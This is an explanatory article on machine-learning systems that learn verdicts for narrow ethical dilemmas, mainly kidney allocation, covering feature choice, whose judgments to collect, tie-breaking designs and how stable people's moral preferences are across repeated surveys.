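# Machine-learning systems for ethical dilemmas in narrow domains

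## What it means to learn answers to a moral dilemma

An ethical dilemma is a choice in which every available action has a moral reason against it. A nurse whose patient refuses an antibiotic can accept the refusal, which puts the patient's health at risk, or press the patient again, which intrudes on a decision that belongs to the patient. Since the mid-2000s, researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways, have built computer systems that learn to answer such dilemmas rather than having each answer programmed in. The researchers supply cases that people have already judged, or a score that rises with good outcomes and falls with bad ones. A learning algorithm uses this material to derive a rule or formula that also covers cases nobody has judged.

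Many of these systems work in a narrow domain, a setting with one recurring kind of dilemma and a small set of possible actions. A case is one instance of the dilemma, described in a form the system can read. A feature is a property of a case or an action that the system may use, such as a patient's age. A verdict is a person's or a system's answer to a case.

### One kidney and two patients

Kidney allocation illustrates these terms. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked 289 people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a single kidney. Three features described each patient: age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one alcoholic drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patients and 8 × 7 / 2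 = 28 pairs of different patients. Each pair is a case and the choice of patient is the verdict, so the domain contains 28 cases.

The set-up simplifies a problem that real kidney exchanges face. Patients who have a willing but medically incompatible donor swap donors, and in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands algorithms work out the swaps. Suppose that one patient with blood type A has a donor of type B, while two patients with type B each have a donor of type A. The type A patient can swap with either of the other two, and the third patient gets no transplant. Both solutions yield two transplants, so an algorithm that only counts transplants has no reason to prefer either, and the outcome depends on details of the software. Freedman and colleagues wanted to use human verdicts only to break such ties, so their method never gives up a transplant to help a preferred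 patient.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the patients more fully, using six features: years of life expected from the transplant, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the operation, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. One sample comparison is between a patient with three dependents who has waited one year and a patient with no dependents who has waited seven. These features, most of which have many possible values, produce far more pairs of patients than any survey could ask people about. To give a verdict on every pair, a system has to generalize from the pairs people have judged to pairs nobody has seen.

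### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

When a system learns from examples, the builder gives it training cases with their verdicts, and the algorithm adjusts the system until its answers match. The builder holds back other judged cases, the test cases, and later uses them to check whether the system has learned something general or only stored the answers. With the 28 kidney pairs, a builder might train on 20 and test on 8.

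Training cases usually fit more than one rule. Suppose that in every training case, two patients who need a kidney differ only in age, and people always chose the younger one. The rule "the younger patient gets the kidney" fits these verdicts perfectly. So does the rule "the younger patient gets the kidney unless that patient drinks heavily and the older one does not". The two rules give different answers only when that exception applies, so both would get full marks on a test without such a case.

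Reinforcement learning needs no judged cases. The system acts, typically in a simulation, receives a reward or a punishment, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A system for allocating kidneys might hand out a long series of simulated kidneys and receive one point for each year of life gained. It would come to favour the patient with the most years to gain, because its builder had decided, in choosing what to reward, that years are what count. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) points out that the designer does not have to commit to a definite ethical stance but must still write the function that scores the outcomes, and that the system can learn only from what it can observe.

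### What people judge and what is right

A kidney system that matches nine in ten of the test verdicts has predicted what people choose, but this doesn't show that they chose well. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), distinguishes descriptive ethics, which studies how people behave and judge, from normative ethics, which sets out criteria for how they should. Builders with a descriptive target compare the system's verdicts with human ones, while those with a normative target check them against a stated standard and may find the system correct where most people are biased. If the standard is that expected years of life alone decide who gets the kidney, a system that penalises heavy drinkers beyond the effect of drinking on those years fails, even if many survey respondents would do the same.

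In practice, builders often train a system on people's judgments and then present it as a help in deciding what ought to happen. One reason is that there is no agreed ethical standard to train on. Nallur found no consensus about which ethical theory suits any particular domain, and little agreement among moral philosophers. Human judgments, however, can be collected. Some researchers therefore treat a society's aggregated opinion as a fallback when principles do not settle a case.

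Another reason, a political one, is that people who will live with a decision should have a say in it, and a model of their preferences is one way to give them that. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) argues that exchange algorithms should prioritise patients according to the values of the community they serve. There is also a hope that the model will improve on the people it copies. Someone asked twice to choose between the same two patients may answer differently the second time out of inattention, and a model that captures the person's general pattern would leave out such slips. Keswani and colleagues are sceptical of current models, but still think the aim worth testing is to capture how people deliberately weigh what matters morally and to discard the noise.

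None of these reasons makes a survey result correct. The political argument supports consulting people, but its strength depends on who is consulted. Freedman and colleagues recruited their respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They called the result a proof of concept and said that real use would require policymakers, doctors and participants in the exchange. The choice of respondents would matter because ethicists, health professionals and the general public prefer different allocation policies, according to earlier research reviewed by Keswani and colleagues. Freedman also stresses that allocation preferences vary widely between individuals, so they must be aggregated somehow before an algorithm can follow "the values of the community".

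The sharpest dispute on this point concerned Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues released in 2021 to judge all kinds of everyday situations. According to Zhong and colleagues, Talat and colleagues objected that Delphi's builders trained it on descriptive data but foresaw a normative use, and that automating moral decisions in this way closes off debate.

Training a system on experts' verdicts is a more direct attempt to teach it what is right. Its builders choose cases on which ethicists agree and treat the agreed answer as correct. But the system still learns only what those ethicists judge to be right. Treating their judgments as correct assumes that they are competent and that their agreement is a sign of truth rather than of shared training.

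### Why builders keep the domain small

A small domain makes the learning problem tractable. With only two possible actions, anyone can check whether the system made the same choice as a person. A builder can also name the features in advance. Delphi took questions in ordinary language, and members of the public soon found that they could steer its answers by rewording the question. A system that describes each kidney patient by three fixed features cannot be steered this way, but it also cannot take anything else into account. If one of the patients has small children, its verdict stays the same, because none of the three features records that fact.

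Experts also agree more often in some domains than in others. Zhong and colleagues single out biomedicine as a field with comparatively wide consensus on particular dilemmas. Biomedicine has a short list of recognised principles: respecting patients' autonomy, promoting their welfare, avoiding harm and treating them justly. Guidelines are less settled in driving, aviation and everyday life, and researchers there have sometimes written their own rules.

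Keeping to agreed cases leaves the disputed ones unanswered, and some authors conclude that machines should not act on those at all. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, reply that declining to act is itself a moral choice. The kidney example supports this, since a kidney that goes to neither patient helps nobody.

Nallur further argues that a machine needs a concrete account of ethical behaviour for its own domain, because people expect different conduct from a self-driving vehicle than from a healthcare robot. Nallur suggests that such domain-specific ethics might be a step towards ethical machines in general, but this is speculation. Nallur found none of the surveyed implementations satisfactorily robust across multiple situations or immune to its designer's bias.

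### From comparing cases to giving verdicts

The first programs for ethical reasoning did not learn, and two of the best known did not answer the dilemmas they were given. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes Truth-Teller, a program that compared pairs of cases about whether to tell the truth. In one pair, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to admit that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction his client needs, and Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers in mid-season that the star player is three months over the age limit.

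The program received each case as a network of people, relationships, possible actions and reasons, and worked in four phases. It first aligned the reasons, and found that both men have a reason of fairness to speak and a reason of benefit to keep quiet. It then qualified them, marking for instance that a lawyer owes a client a high degree of trust. Next it selected the similarities and differences most useful for an argument, and finally it turned them into prose. The output argued both that Victor has the stronger case for honesty, because of his duty to the client, and that Terry does, because he would set an example to children and his motives for speaking are unselfish. The program did not decide between them. Five professional ethicists scored its comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of cases, so the evaluation measured the quality of the analysis and not the correctness of any verdict.

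SIROCCO, the successor, worked on the professional ethics of engineers. A user encoded a new case as a sequence of events in a restricted language, and the program returned provisions of the ethics code and past cases that might be relevant. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) observes that principles are too abstract to apply by deduction, but that experts tie a principle to particular facts when they explain a past decision. Collected over many cases, these ties define the principle by its applications. McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version that lacked this information, and the results supported the idea that the information helps to predict which principles and cases are relevant. SIROCCO also outperformed a search of the cases' text.

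McLaren's later chapter, *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), explains why a programmer might choose not to have a program give verdicts. Ethical principles are hard to apply by formal deduction, philosophers have no agreed theory, and every theory needs simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation before a computer can use it. Builders of learning systems accept such simplifications so that their systems can give an answer, as did some programmers who wrote their programs by hand. Users of one such program, Jeremy (2005), estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person and how likely it was, and the program then recommended the action with the greatest net pleasure.

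From 2006, systems began to learn directly from people's moral verdicts. MedEthEx, an adviser for healthcare workers, and a neural network by Marcello Guarini both learned from small sets of judged cases. Mass surveys followed. The largest, a website called the Moral Machine, gathered over 40 million decisions about unavoidable car accidents. Delphi learned from a large corpus that its builders compiled from existing datasets of people's moral judgments. Recent studies put narrow dilemmas to language models, which are trained on vast amounts of general text and answer questions in ordinary language. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tests how these models choose between kidney patients.

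By 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues had collected 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They sorted the machines into top-down systems, which start from a theory, bottom-up systems, which learn from data, and hybrids. The ethical theory a machine embodies is often unclear. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified every paper by ethical theory, and after several rounds of discussion they still could not agree on four of the papers.

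### The order of the work

To build a system of this kind, the builder chooses a dilemma, decides which features will describe its cases, collects verdicts or designs rewards, lets an algorithm learn from them, and tests the result. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who built MedEthEx, give a similar sequence on their website Machine Ethics: find cases with general agreement, extract the relevant features and duties, form a principle that balances the duties when they conflict, and install it in a working system.

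Their list has no separate step for testing, which is the least settled part of the field. Nallur found that many researchers test a machine on a well-known dilemma, most often the runaway trolley, and count the implementation as a success if the machine resolves it in a particular way. Five years later Zhong and colleagues still found no standard measure, and they found that many systems had been published with no evaluation at all. Even a careful test depends on the builder's earlier choices. A builder who leaves dependents out of the description of kidney patients will leave them out of the test cases too, and the system can then score perfectly without anyone learning whether dependents should have counted.

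## Choosing the dilemma, the system's role and the features

Before collecting any verdicts, a builder has to choose which dilemma the system will address, how people will use its answers, and which features will describe each case. These choices depend on one another. For example, a system that only advises can leave the hardest cases to its user, so its builder can choose a dilemma that few people would let a machine decide alone.

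### Agreed and disputed dilemmas

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson hold that people should not let machines act on their own in a domain where there is no consensus on the right behaviour. They defend this rule in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which eight researchers answer critics of machine ethics.

There are technical and moral reasons for the rule. Anderson, Anderson and Armen wrote in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006) that their method can learn only as far as the experts agree. Where experts disagree, a builder cannot tell a mistake from a minority opinion. The moral reason concerns responsibility. The Andersons do not think a machine can bear responsibility for what it does, so the blame falls on its designers, and a designer who automates one side of an unresolved dispute imposes that side on everyone the machine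 deals with. The rule still permits systems for many dilemmas that are not matters of life and death. For example, the Andersons' eldercare robot has to weigh reminding a patient about medication against respecting the patient's wishes and keeping its own battery charged.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, focus instead on disputed cases, because somebody has to decide those anyway. A transplant surgeon told them about a 3 a.m. phone call after a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney, and no time to review their charts. Committees have more time, but their members often hold different values from the local community. The public pays for public hospitals, so it has some right to have its values represented, and it may have valid concerns that experts miss. Many of the people surveyed wanted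 transplant centres to consider dependents, violent crime and behaviour that caused the kidney disease. Most exchanges currently use none of these. The existing procedure isn't neutral either. Freedman describes the priorities of the US national exchange as set by a committee in an opaque, ad hoc way.

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) looks for ways of combining people's preferences that come as close as possible to an underlying ethical principle. This approach assumes that such a principle exists, but Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that even experts can rationally disagree about a dilemma. Some people would rather leave such dilemmas to chance, according to *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

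How easily a system can be defended depends largely on what happens if it gives no answer. A nurse without the system's advice still talks to the patient and decides. If a kidney exchange has no way to rank two patients, the choice between them depends on an arbitrary detail of the software. A survey is easy to defend as an improvement on that arbitrary choice, but much harder to defend as an improvement on an attentive person. The two camps differ less in practice than in principle, since the Andersons' rule forbids only autonomous action and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave the final decision to the doctor.

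Anderson and colleagues chose the refusal of treatment as the dilemma for MedEthEx for five reasons, one of which was agreement among experts. The four duties of biomedical ethics were also more manageable than the seven on the philosopher W. D. Ross's general list. (A duty here is an obligation that counts for or against an action and that a stronger one can outweigh.) One member of the team had a background in biomedical ethics. The need for advice was growing, with new biomedical research and an ageing population. Finally, healthcare workers would probably have the information needed to judge which duties a case involves and how strongly. This matters because a system that needs to be told whether a patient's refusal is free of outside pressure is no use to someone who cannot find out.

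### Adviser, tie-breaker or decider

Anderson and colleagues gave four reasons for building an adviser before a machine that acts:

- An adviser can serve a select group of people in a limited number of circumstances, which makes the task smaller.
- The public will probably accept it more easily, because people still make the ethical decisions.
- It can ask its user for the facts it needs.
- Experts do not agree on every dilemma, and an adviser can pass the difficult ones to the user.

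However, users may find it hard to supply the facts a system asks for. With MedEthEx, the user must say whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous, which is often the hardest thing to judge in the case. Nallur notes that nobody tested MedEthEx with users in a real setting, so it is unknown whether its advice would improve anyone's decisions.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose an adviser that predicts the user's verdict. It would learn from a surgeon's choices in hundreds of kidney cases, then estimate what the surgeon would decide without ignorance, confusion or bias. If the prediction matched the surgeon's choice at 3 a.m., the surgeon could be more confident; if not, they would have reason to stop and perhaps call the ethics committee. The scheme depends on the correction for bias, because without it a prejudice that runs through all of the surgeon's training verdicts would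 also appear in the prediction, and a match would give the surgeon unwarranted confidence.

A tie-breaker acts without a person's approval, but only between options that are equally good by a more important goal. Freedman and colleagues designed theirs to work in two steps. The standard algorithm first finds the largest number of patients, Q, who can get a kidney. A second search considers only solutions that serve at least Q patients and picks the one with the highest total score, based on scores learned from the survey. They imposed this limit because respondents had only compared one patient with another, not groups of different sizes.

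Even with this limit, the scores affect who gets matched. Over five simulated years, the exchange matched about 62% of patient-donor pairs with or without the scores. With them, it matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference fell on pairs with hard-to-match blood types, who already have the fewest chances of a match. Freedman adds that the scores are fixed. A patient of the higher-ranked type therefore wins every direct tie, even when only a modest majority of respondents preferred that type.

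In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, Conitzer (2024) gives reasons for letting a system decide outright, without claiming that they outweigh the risks. A self-driving car may have to brake or swerve before its passenger understands the situation. An advertising system makes millions of small choices about what to show to whom, too many for people to make one by one. A policy fixed in advance is also harder to corrupt with bribes than an official, and anyone with access can test it on many inputs.

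Conitzer's argument about kidney exchange applies even to systems that seem only to advise. Suppose the software proposes several solutions and a committee picks one. The number of feasible solutions grows exponentially, so the software can show only a few. If it selects them without moral criteria, the committee may never see a good one. Using moral criteria means that the software makes most of the moral decision before the committee chooses.

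According to Conitzer, the risk depends largely on whether people can review the decisions. When decisions are automated for speed, nobody can step in, so the damage has no inherent limit. People can check a sample when the reason is scale. Review is awkward when the reason is transparency, because officials who can overrule the system can bring back the favouritism it was meant to prevent. Conitzer suggests letting them overrule it only by a supermajority.

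A system can also change roles. GenEth, the Andersons' later program, began as a tool for recording medical ethicists' decisions. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), its developers then connected it to a robot simulator, where it chose among six actions, such as charging the robot or notifying an overseer. This required the machine to supply an input that had previously been a professional's considered judgment.

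### One kidney case in three formats

A kidney can go to either patient A, who has three dependents and has waited one year, or patient B, who has no dependents and has waited seven years. The patients are otherwise alike.

Anderson and colleagues describe an action by how far it satisfies or violates each duty, on a scale from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction). In MedEthEx, −2 for nonmaleficence, the duty to avoid harm, means that the action will probably cause the patient severe harm that was preventable. They did not encode kidney cases, but an encoding in their style might look like this:

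| Duty | Kidney to A | Kidney to B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence (doing good) | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Justice | −1 | +1 | −2 |

A scores higher on beneficence because three other people benefit. Passing over B does more harm, assuming that seven years of waiting have left B in greater danger, and is also unfair because B has waited longer. The learning algorithm uses the differences in the last column. This format keeps the moral meaning of the case, so whatever the system learns will read as a rule about duties.

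Reducing a case to three numbers loses facts about it. A quite different pair of patients could produce the same numbers, and the system would have to treat both cases alike. Much of the moral judgment also happens before learning starts. Someone who thinks dependents are irrelevant would enter +1 for beneficence on both sides, and the data would not show that anyone had disagreed. This case also depends on justice, which MedEthEx left out. Its builders planned to add justice later, but did not yet know how far bioethicists would agree about it.

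As a list of attributes, the case is A = (3, 1) and B = (0, 7). A clerk can fill in the list without taking a moral position, and the algorithm must learn from the verdicts how dependents and waiting time count. The list keeps exact quantities but doesn't show whether A's dependents are toddlers or elderly parents.

A short narrative might say that A is raising three children and joined the waiting list last year, while B lives alone and has waited seven years. A narrative can include facts that nobody planned for, but its wording also conveys information, so "lives alone" may make readers more or less sympathetic to B. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg explain that learning directly from such text takes a lot of data because the algorithm cannot assume which words matter. It needs enough examples to learn that even the difference between "a" and "the" is irrelevant. It may then predict verdicts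 from patterns that no person would recognise as reasons.

Builders can describe a case to people in one format and to the system in another. Freedman and colleagues' respondents read a sentence about each patient, while the algorithm received only a code for the patient's type. Respondents can then base their choices on guesses that are not recorded in the code. Those who read "skin cancer in remission", for example, had to judge the prognosis themselves. Freedman and colleagues say that people making real decisions should have expert advice on prognosis.

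### Who decides that a feature may not count

In MedEthEx, the list of duties came from a textbook and an ethicist on the team. Freedman and colleagues let survey respondents propose features and kept the most popular. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a longer procedure. They ask people what should and should not influence who gets a kidney, then remove vague wording and duplicates and add features that ethicists have proposed. New respondents check the edited list. The result is three separate lists of relevant, irrelevant and controversial features.

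In their preliminary results, the vast majority excluded race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance. Almost everyone accepted urgency, waiting time and the likelihood of success. Mental health, criminal record and number of dependents were controversial. The builder still has to decide whether to include the controversial features. Including a criminal record lets it affect who gets a kidney, while leaving it out settles the dispute in favour of those who object.

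Deleting a feature does not remove its influence, because other features may carry the same information. A postal code, for instance, carries information about race and wealth. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest checking for this influence by comparing how often black and white patients get a kidney when their other features are equal. To make that comparison, the builder has to record race while keeping it out of the system's input.

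### How people use the features

Even a good list of features doesn't show how people combine them. Keswani and colleagues studied this by interviewing 20 people in the United States between January and July 2024. They recruited members of the public through Prolific, an online participant pool, and asked them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for kidney allocation. The interviewees first discussed which features should count, then explained their choices in three comparisons of patients, and finally gave their views on using AI in kidney allocation.

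The researchers tailored one comparison to each interviewee by setting two features that the person had called relevant against each other. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers to them. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of these and 12 to 8 on the other.

Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature non-linearly. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Others counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years. Some features mattered only in combination. For example, two interviewees counted child dependents only if the children or the patient were young. In hard cases, some people based their decision on one prominent feature and others added up points. A few would give little weight to features they thought potentially unfair,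 or use them only to break ties.

Four people changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that working hours should not matter but later used them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their decisions. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in this domain, but 17 urged caution and recommended substantial human oversight. One worried that a machine would not rank priorities the same way, while another liked the idea of following a fair program and not having to feel guilty.

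These findings are awkward for the commonest kind of model, which multiplies each feature by a weight (a number that says how much the feature counts), adds up the results and picks the patient with the higher total. Take someone who cares whether a patient has any dependents, but not how many, and who otherwise favours the longer wait:

- Offered a patient with one dependent and three years' wait or a patient with none and four years, this person picks the one with a dependent. To match, a dependent must weigh more than a year of waiting.
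- Offered a patient with two dependents and three years' wait or a patient with one and four years, the same person picks the longer wait. To match, a dependent must weigh less than a year of waiting.

No pair of weights can produce both verdicts. The builder could replace the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature for whether someone has any, but that would misrepresent the views of the next person, who counts every child.

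In a follow-up, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for prediction. Their models learn a separate curve for each feature, which can include thresholds, and can let one feature change how the others count. The researchers fitted a model to each person's pairwise choices (questions in which the person picks one of two patients) and tested it on held-back choices. For 15 people in one earlier study, the new models and ordinary weighted sums both averaged 90% accuracy. For 40 people in another, the new models averaged 90% and the weighted sums 89%. The gap was wider, 89% against 85%, for simulated decision-makers that the researchers had programmed to follow rules from the interviews.

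Weighted sums probably predict choices so well because, in most pairs, a threshold and a straight line favour the same patient. They are worse at showing why a person made a choice. In the new model of one real participant's choices, life expectancy mattered only if the patient had no dependents. A weighted sum did not capture this condition, yet it was only two percentage points less accurate. That may be tolerable in a system that only breaks ties, but a system that has to explain its advice would give the wrong reason.

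Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of these habits are. Even in a random sample, 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 27% to 73%, and this sample consisted of Americans willing to be interviewed online. Two of the three comparisons were chosen for their difficulty, which may have raised the number of people who wavered. The interviewers had also mentioned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and some interviewees based their waiting-time threshold on that remark. The study also can't establish whether people's stated reasons were their actual reasons, or whether they would choose the same way with a real kidney. It does show that some people reason in these ways, which makes it doubtful that a plain weighted sum describes how everyone decides.

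### Signs of a badly chosen feature set

Requests for more information are an early sign that a case description leaves out something relevant. Four interviewees said they needed to know more before they could make a firm choice, and people who guess at the missing details may guess differently the next time. It is a clearer sign when the same experts confidently give opposite verdicts on two cases with identical descriptions. They must be using something the descriptions leave out, and no algorithm can recover it from the data. With graded duties, a builder can also ask two users to encode the same case separately. If their numbers differ, the system's verdict may depend on who entered the case.

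Overlapping features cause a different problem. Eight interviewees treated age as a stand-in for the years a patient would gain. If a data set contains both features and they always vary together, the algorithm can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily, so the weights don't show which one mattered. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg recommend varying life expectancy independently of age to separate their effects. Features can also be too coarse. Freedman and colleagues used only two ages in their survey, 30 and 70, and say that a real exchange would need more. Data on only those ages would give a system no basis for a verdict on a patient of 50.

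## Collecting verdicts and measuring how steady they are

After choosing the features, a builder needs people to judge the cases. They may be ethicists, members of the public, or people the decisions affect, such as patients and transplant staff. Most surveys present each case to each person once, which assumes the person would give the same answer next week. People often change their answers on hard cases, which limits how well any system can match the people it learns from.

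### Whose verdicts to collect

Ethicists can claim training in moral argument, but they are few and have little time. In *Indecision Modeling*, a study of choices between kidney patients, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) note that experts who represent a larger group often have very little time to express their preferences. A builder who relies on experts therefore needs a method that can learn from few verdicts.

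Verdicts from members of the public cost much less. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, paid $12 an hour for sessions of 60 comparisons that took about 22 minutes, or about seven cents a verdict. The public also pays for hospitals and supplies both the donors and the patients, which strengthens its claim to be heard. However, most people have given the question little thought. *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* reports on focus groups whose members mostly knew little about current policy, struggled to prioritize one patient over another and gave inconsistent preferences.

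Patients and staff know more but are harder to reach. Clark, Leech and colleagues (2012), in *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, recruited 908 patients and 113 healthcare professionals in Britain through a kidney charity's newsletter and professional directories. Although they translated the questionnaire into five languages, only 7.7% of the patients who stated their ethnicity were non-white, compared with an expected 20.3%. They asked each respondent for only nine choices to avoid tiring people who were ill.

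Clark and colleagues found significant differences between patients and professionals on five of seven criteria, though some of the gaps are small. Patients gave being a year younger the same weight as two extra months on the waiting list, while professionals gave it the same weight as six. Professionals also preferred recipients with no other life-shortening disease to those with a moderate one, while patients showed no such preference. *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation* found that patients stressed fair access and rarely argued for the greatest total gain in health.

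Having a stake in the outcome can also affect a verdict. White patients in the British survey gave priority to close tissue matches, but ethnic-minority patients did not. Clark and colleagues suggest that this is because minority patients have fewer closely matched donors. The minority patients' view could reflect self-interest, or awareness of an unfairness that other people overlook. A builder who dismisses it as bias may discard the most useful information in the survey.

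People may also slant their answers on purpose. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, point out that small rural transplant centres gain and urban centres lose when organs travel further, so staff at each have a reason to exaggerate or play down the importance of distance. Patients and their families have a similar reason to exaggerate the importance of whatever would move them up the list. A well-known theorem implies that any reasonable voting rule can be manipulated in this way.

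In *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*, Larkin (2022) describes an exercise in which the US transplant network, OPTN, asked people to compare priorities for allocating kidneys. Of the 431 participants, 65% were transplant hospital professionals, 10% were patients and 1% came from the general public or other groups. One participant who favoured hard-to-match patients mentioned being hard to match. Larkin warns that this was not a public opinion survey, and gives the results with six groups counted equally as well. According to OPTN (2025), the network's committees used the community's feedback to draft the first weights for the priorities.

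A builder who records each respondent's group can fit a separate model to each group and see where the groups conflict. Pooling the answers first hides any conflict in an average that mostly reflects the group with the most respondents.

### Asking the same people again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people recruited online to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, three designed to be easy and three to divide opinion. The researchers swapped the patients' positions on the screen and shuffled the features to make the repeats harder to recognise. Their first study used four features per patient and their second used five. They analysed everyone who gave at least 300 answers, which was 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

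Response instability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that differ from their most common answer. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has an instability of 20%. Average instability was 1% or less for the easy cases, but for the divisive ones it was 5% to 10% in the first study and 12% to 14% in the second. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six cases.

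In one of the divisive cases, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours a week and was obese. Patient A received 53% of all the answers.

The best explanation for the changes was that the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's other answers to estimate how highly that person rated the two patients, and found that people changed their answers more often when the ratings were nearly equal. Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. The second study asked people to confirm every choice, and they went back to correct fewer than 2% of their choices. In the case above, people also took longer on average when they departed from their usual answer, 13.7 seconds compared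 with 9.1. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the changes either. In one easy case the patients differed on all five features, and people still gave their usual answer 99% of the time.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Much of the disagreement came from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since models of simulated people who followed a fixed rule without exception agreed on only 89%. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining nine points as evidence that people changed how they decided. But random slips would also make the models differ, and the comparison can't separate slips from real changes.

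### A larger study with graded difficulty

In the 2025 study, Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with many more people. Of the 1,410 who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five. The sessions were about two days apart on average. Each had 60 comparisons between patients with eight features, and six cases appeared twice in every session:

- In two cases, one feature favoured one patient and the other seven favoured the other.
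- In two cases, two features favoured each patient and the remaining four were equal.
- In two cases, four features favoured each patient.

Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was significantly higher for the four cases with evenly balanced features. It was also higher among people whose choices depended on many features.

To look for drift, the researchers fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions on the same 10,000 random pairs. They corrected the agreement between two models for chance, using the formula (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the score is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The small number of answers per model cannot explain this decline, because it was the same for every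 session.

Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants at the median on both measures. They classed 147 people as steady in both their answers and their models, 153 as unsteady in both, and the other 104 as unsteady in only one. The steady group started with few features and relied increasingly on the most important one. The group unsteady in both used the most features and kept changing how much weight they gave each one.

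These differences affected how well a system could learn from each person. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unsteady in both than for the steady group. The gap was only 5 points for a single language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers, but that model made more errors than the individual networks in every group. In three of four tests, errors for the unsteadiest group also rose with the number of questions since training.

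Some link between instability and error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict a person who answers at random. The size of the gap in error between steady and unsteady participants still matters, because a system that builds a personal model of each participant will represent people who use simple, steady rules far better than people who weigh many things.

### The limit on accuracy

Suppose a person judges the same case many times, giving one answer 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. A model that always gives the more common answer will match 80% of the person's answers, and no model that sees only the case can do better. A model that chose between the two answers at random, in the same proportions as the person, would match only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

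If a person gives their usual answer to a dilemma 80% of the time, two of their answers to it will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, since either one can be the unusual answer. If they depart from their usual answer only 6% of the time, two answers will differ about 11% of the time, and a model that always predicts the usual answer can match 94% of their answers.

A system can therefore agree with a person more often than the person agrees with their own earlier answers. In the first example, the rates are 80% and 68%. Any system that always gives the person's usual answer will achieve this, so the higher rate is not a sign of better moral judgment.

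The calculation assumes that each answer is independent of the last and that everyone wavers equally. If half the people never waver and the other half depart from their usual answer 40% of the time, average instability is still 20% and the limit is still 80%, but two answers from the same person differ only 24% of the time on average. The limit also depends on the cases. A model that matches 79% of answers is close to the limit if the test cases are as hard as the hardest ones in the 2025 study, but far below it if they are easy. A builder should therefore measure instability on a sample of the actual test cases.

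A few repetitions will underestimate instability. Someone who chooses between two patients by tossing a coin each time has a true instability of 50%, but over six answers they will usually pick one patient more often by chance, so their measured instability would average about 34%.

### Noise or a change of mind

Two people could each choose patient A five times and patient B five times over ten sessions, one by alternating and the other by switching once, after the fifth session. Both have an instability of 50%, but only the second seems to have changed their mind. Builders should therefore keep the order of the answers as well as the totals. Repeating a case within a session also helps, because if a person's two answers on the same day differ as often as answers a week apart, the differences are more likely to be noise than a change of mind.

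Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for why the steady participants used fewer features over time. The participants may have grown tired and compared whatever was easiest, in which case a builder should prefer their early answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting reasons too. In the researchers' earlier interviews, people explained thresholds and doubts that a list of choices would not reveal.

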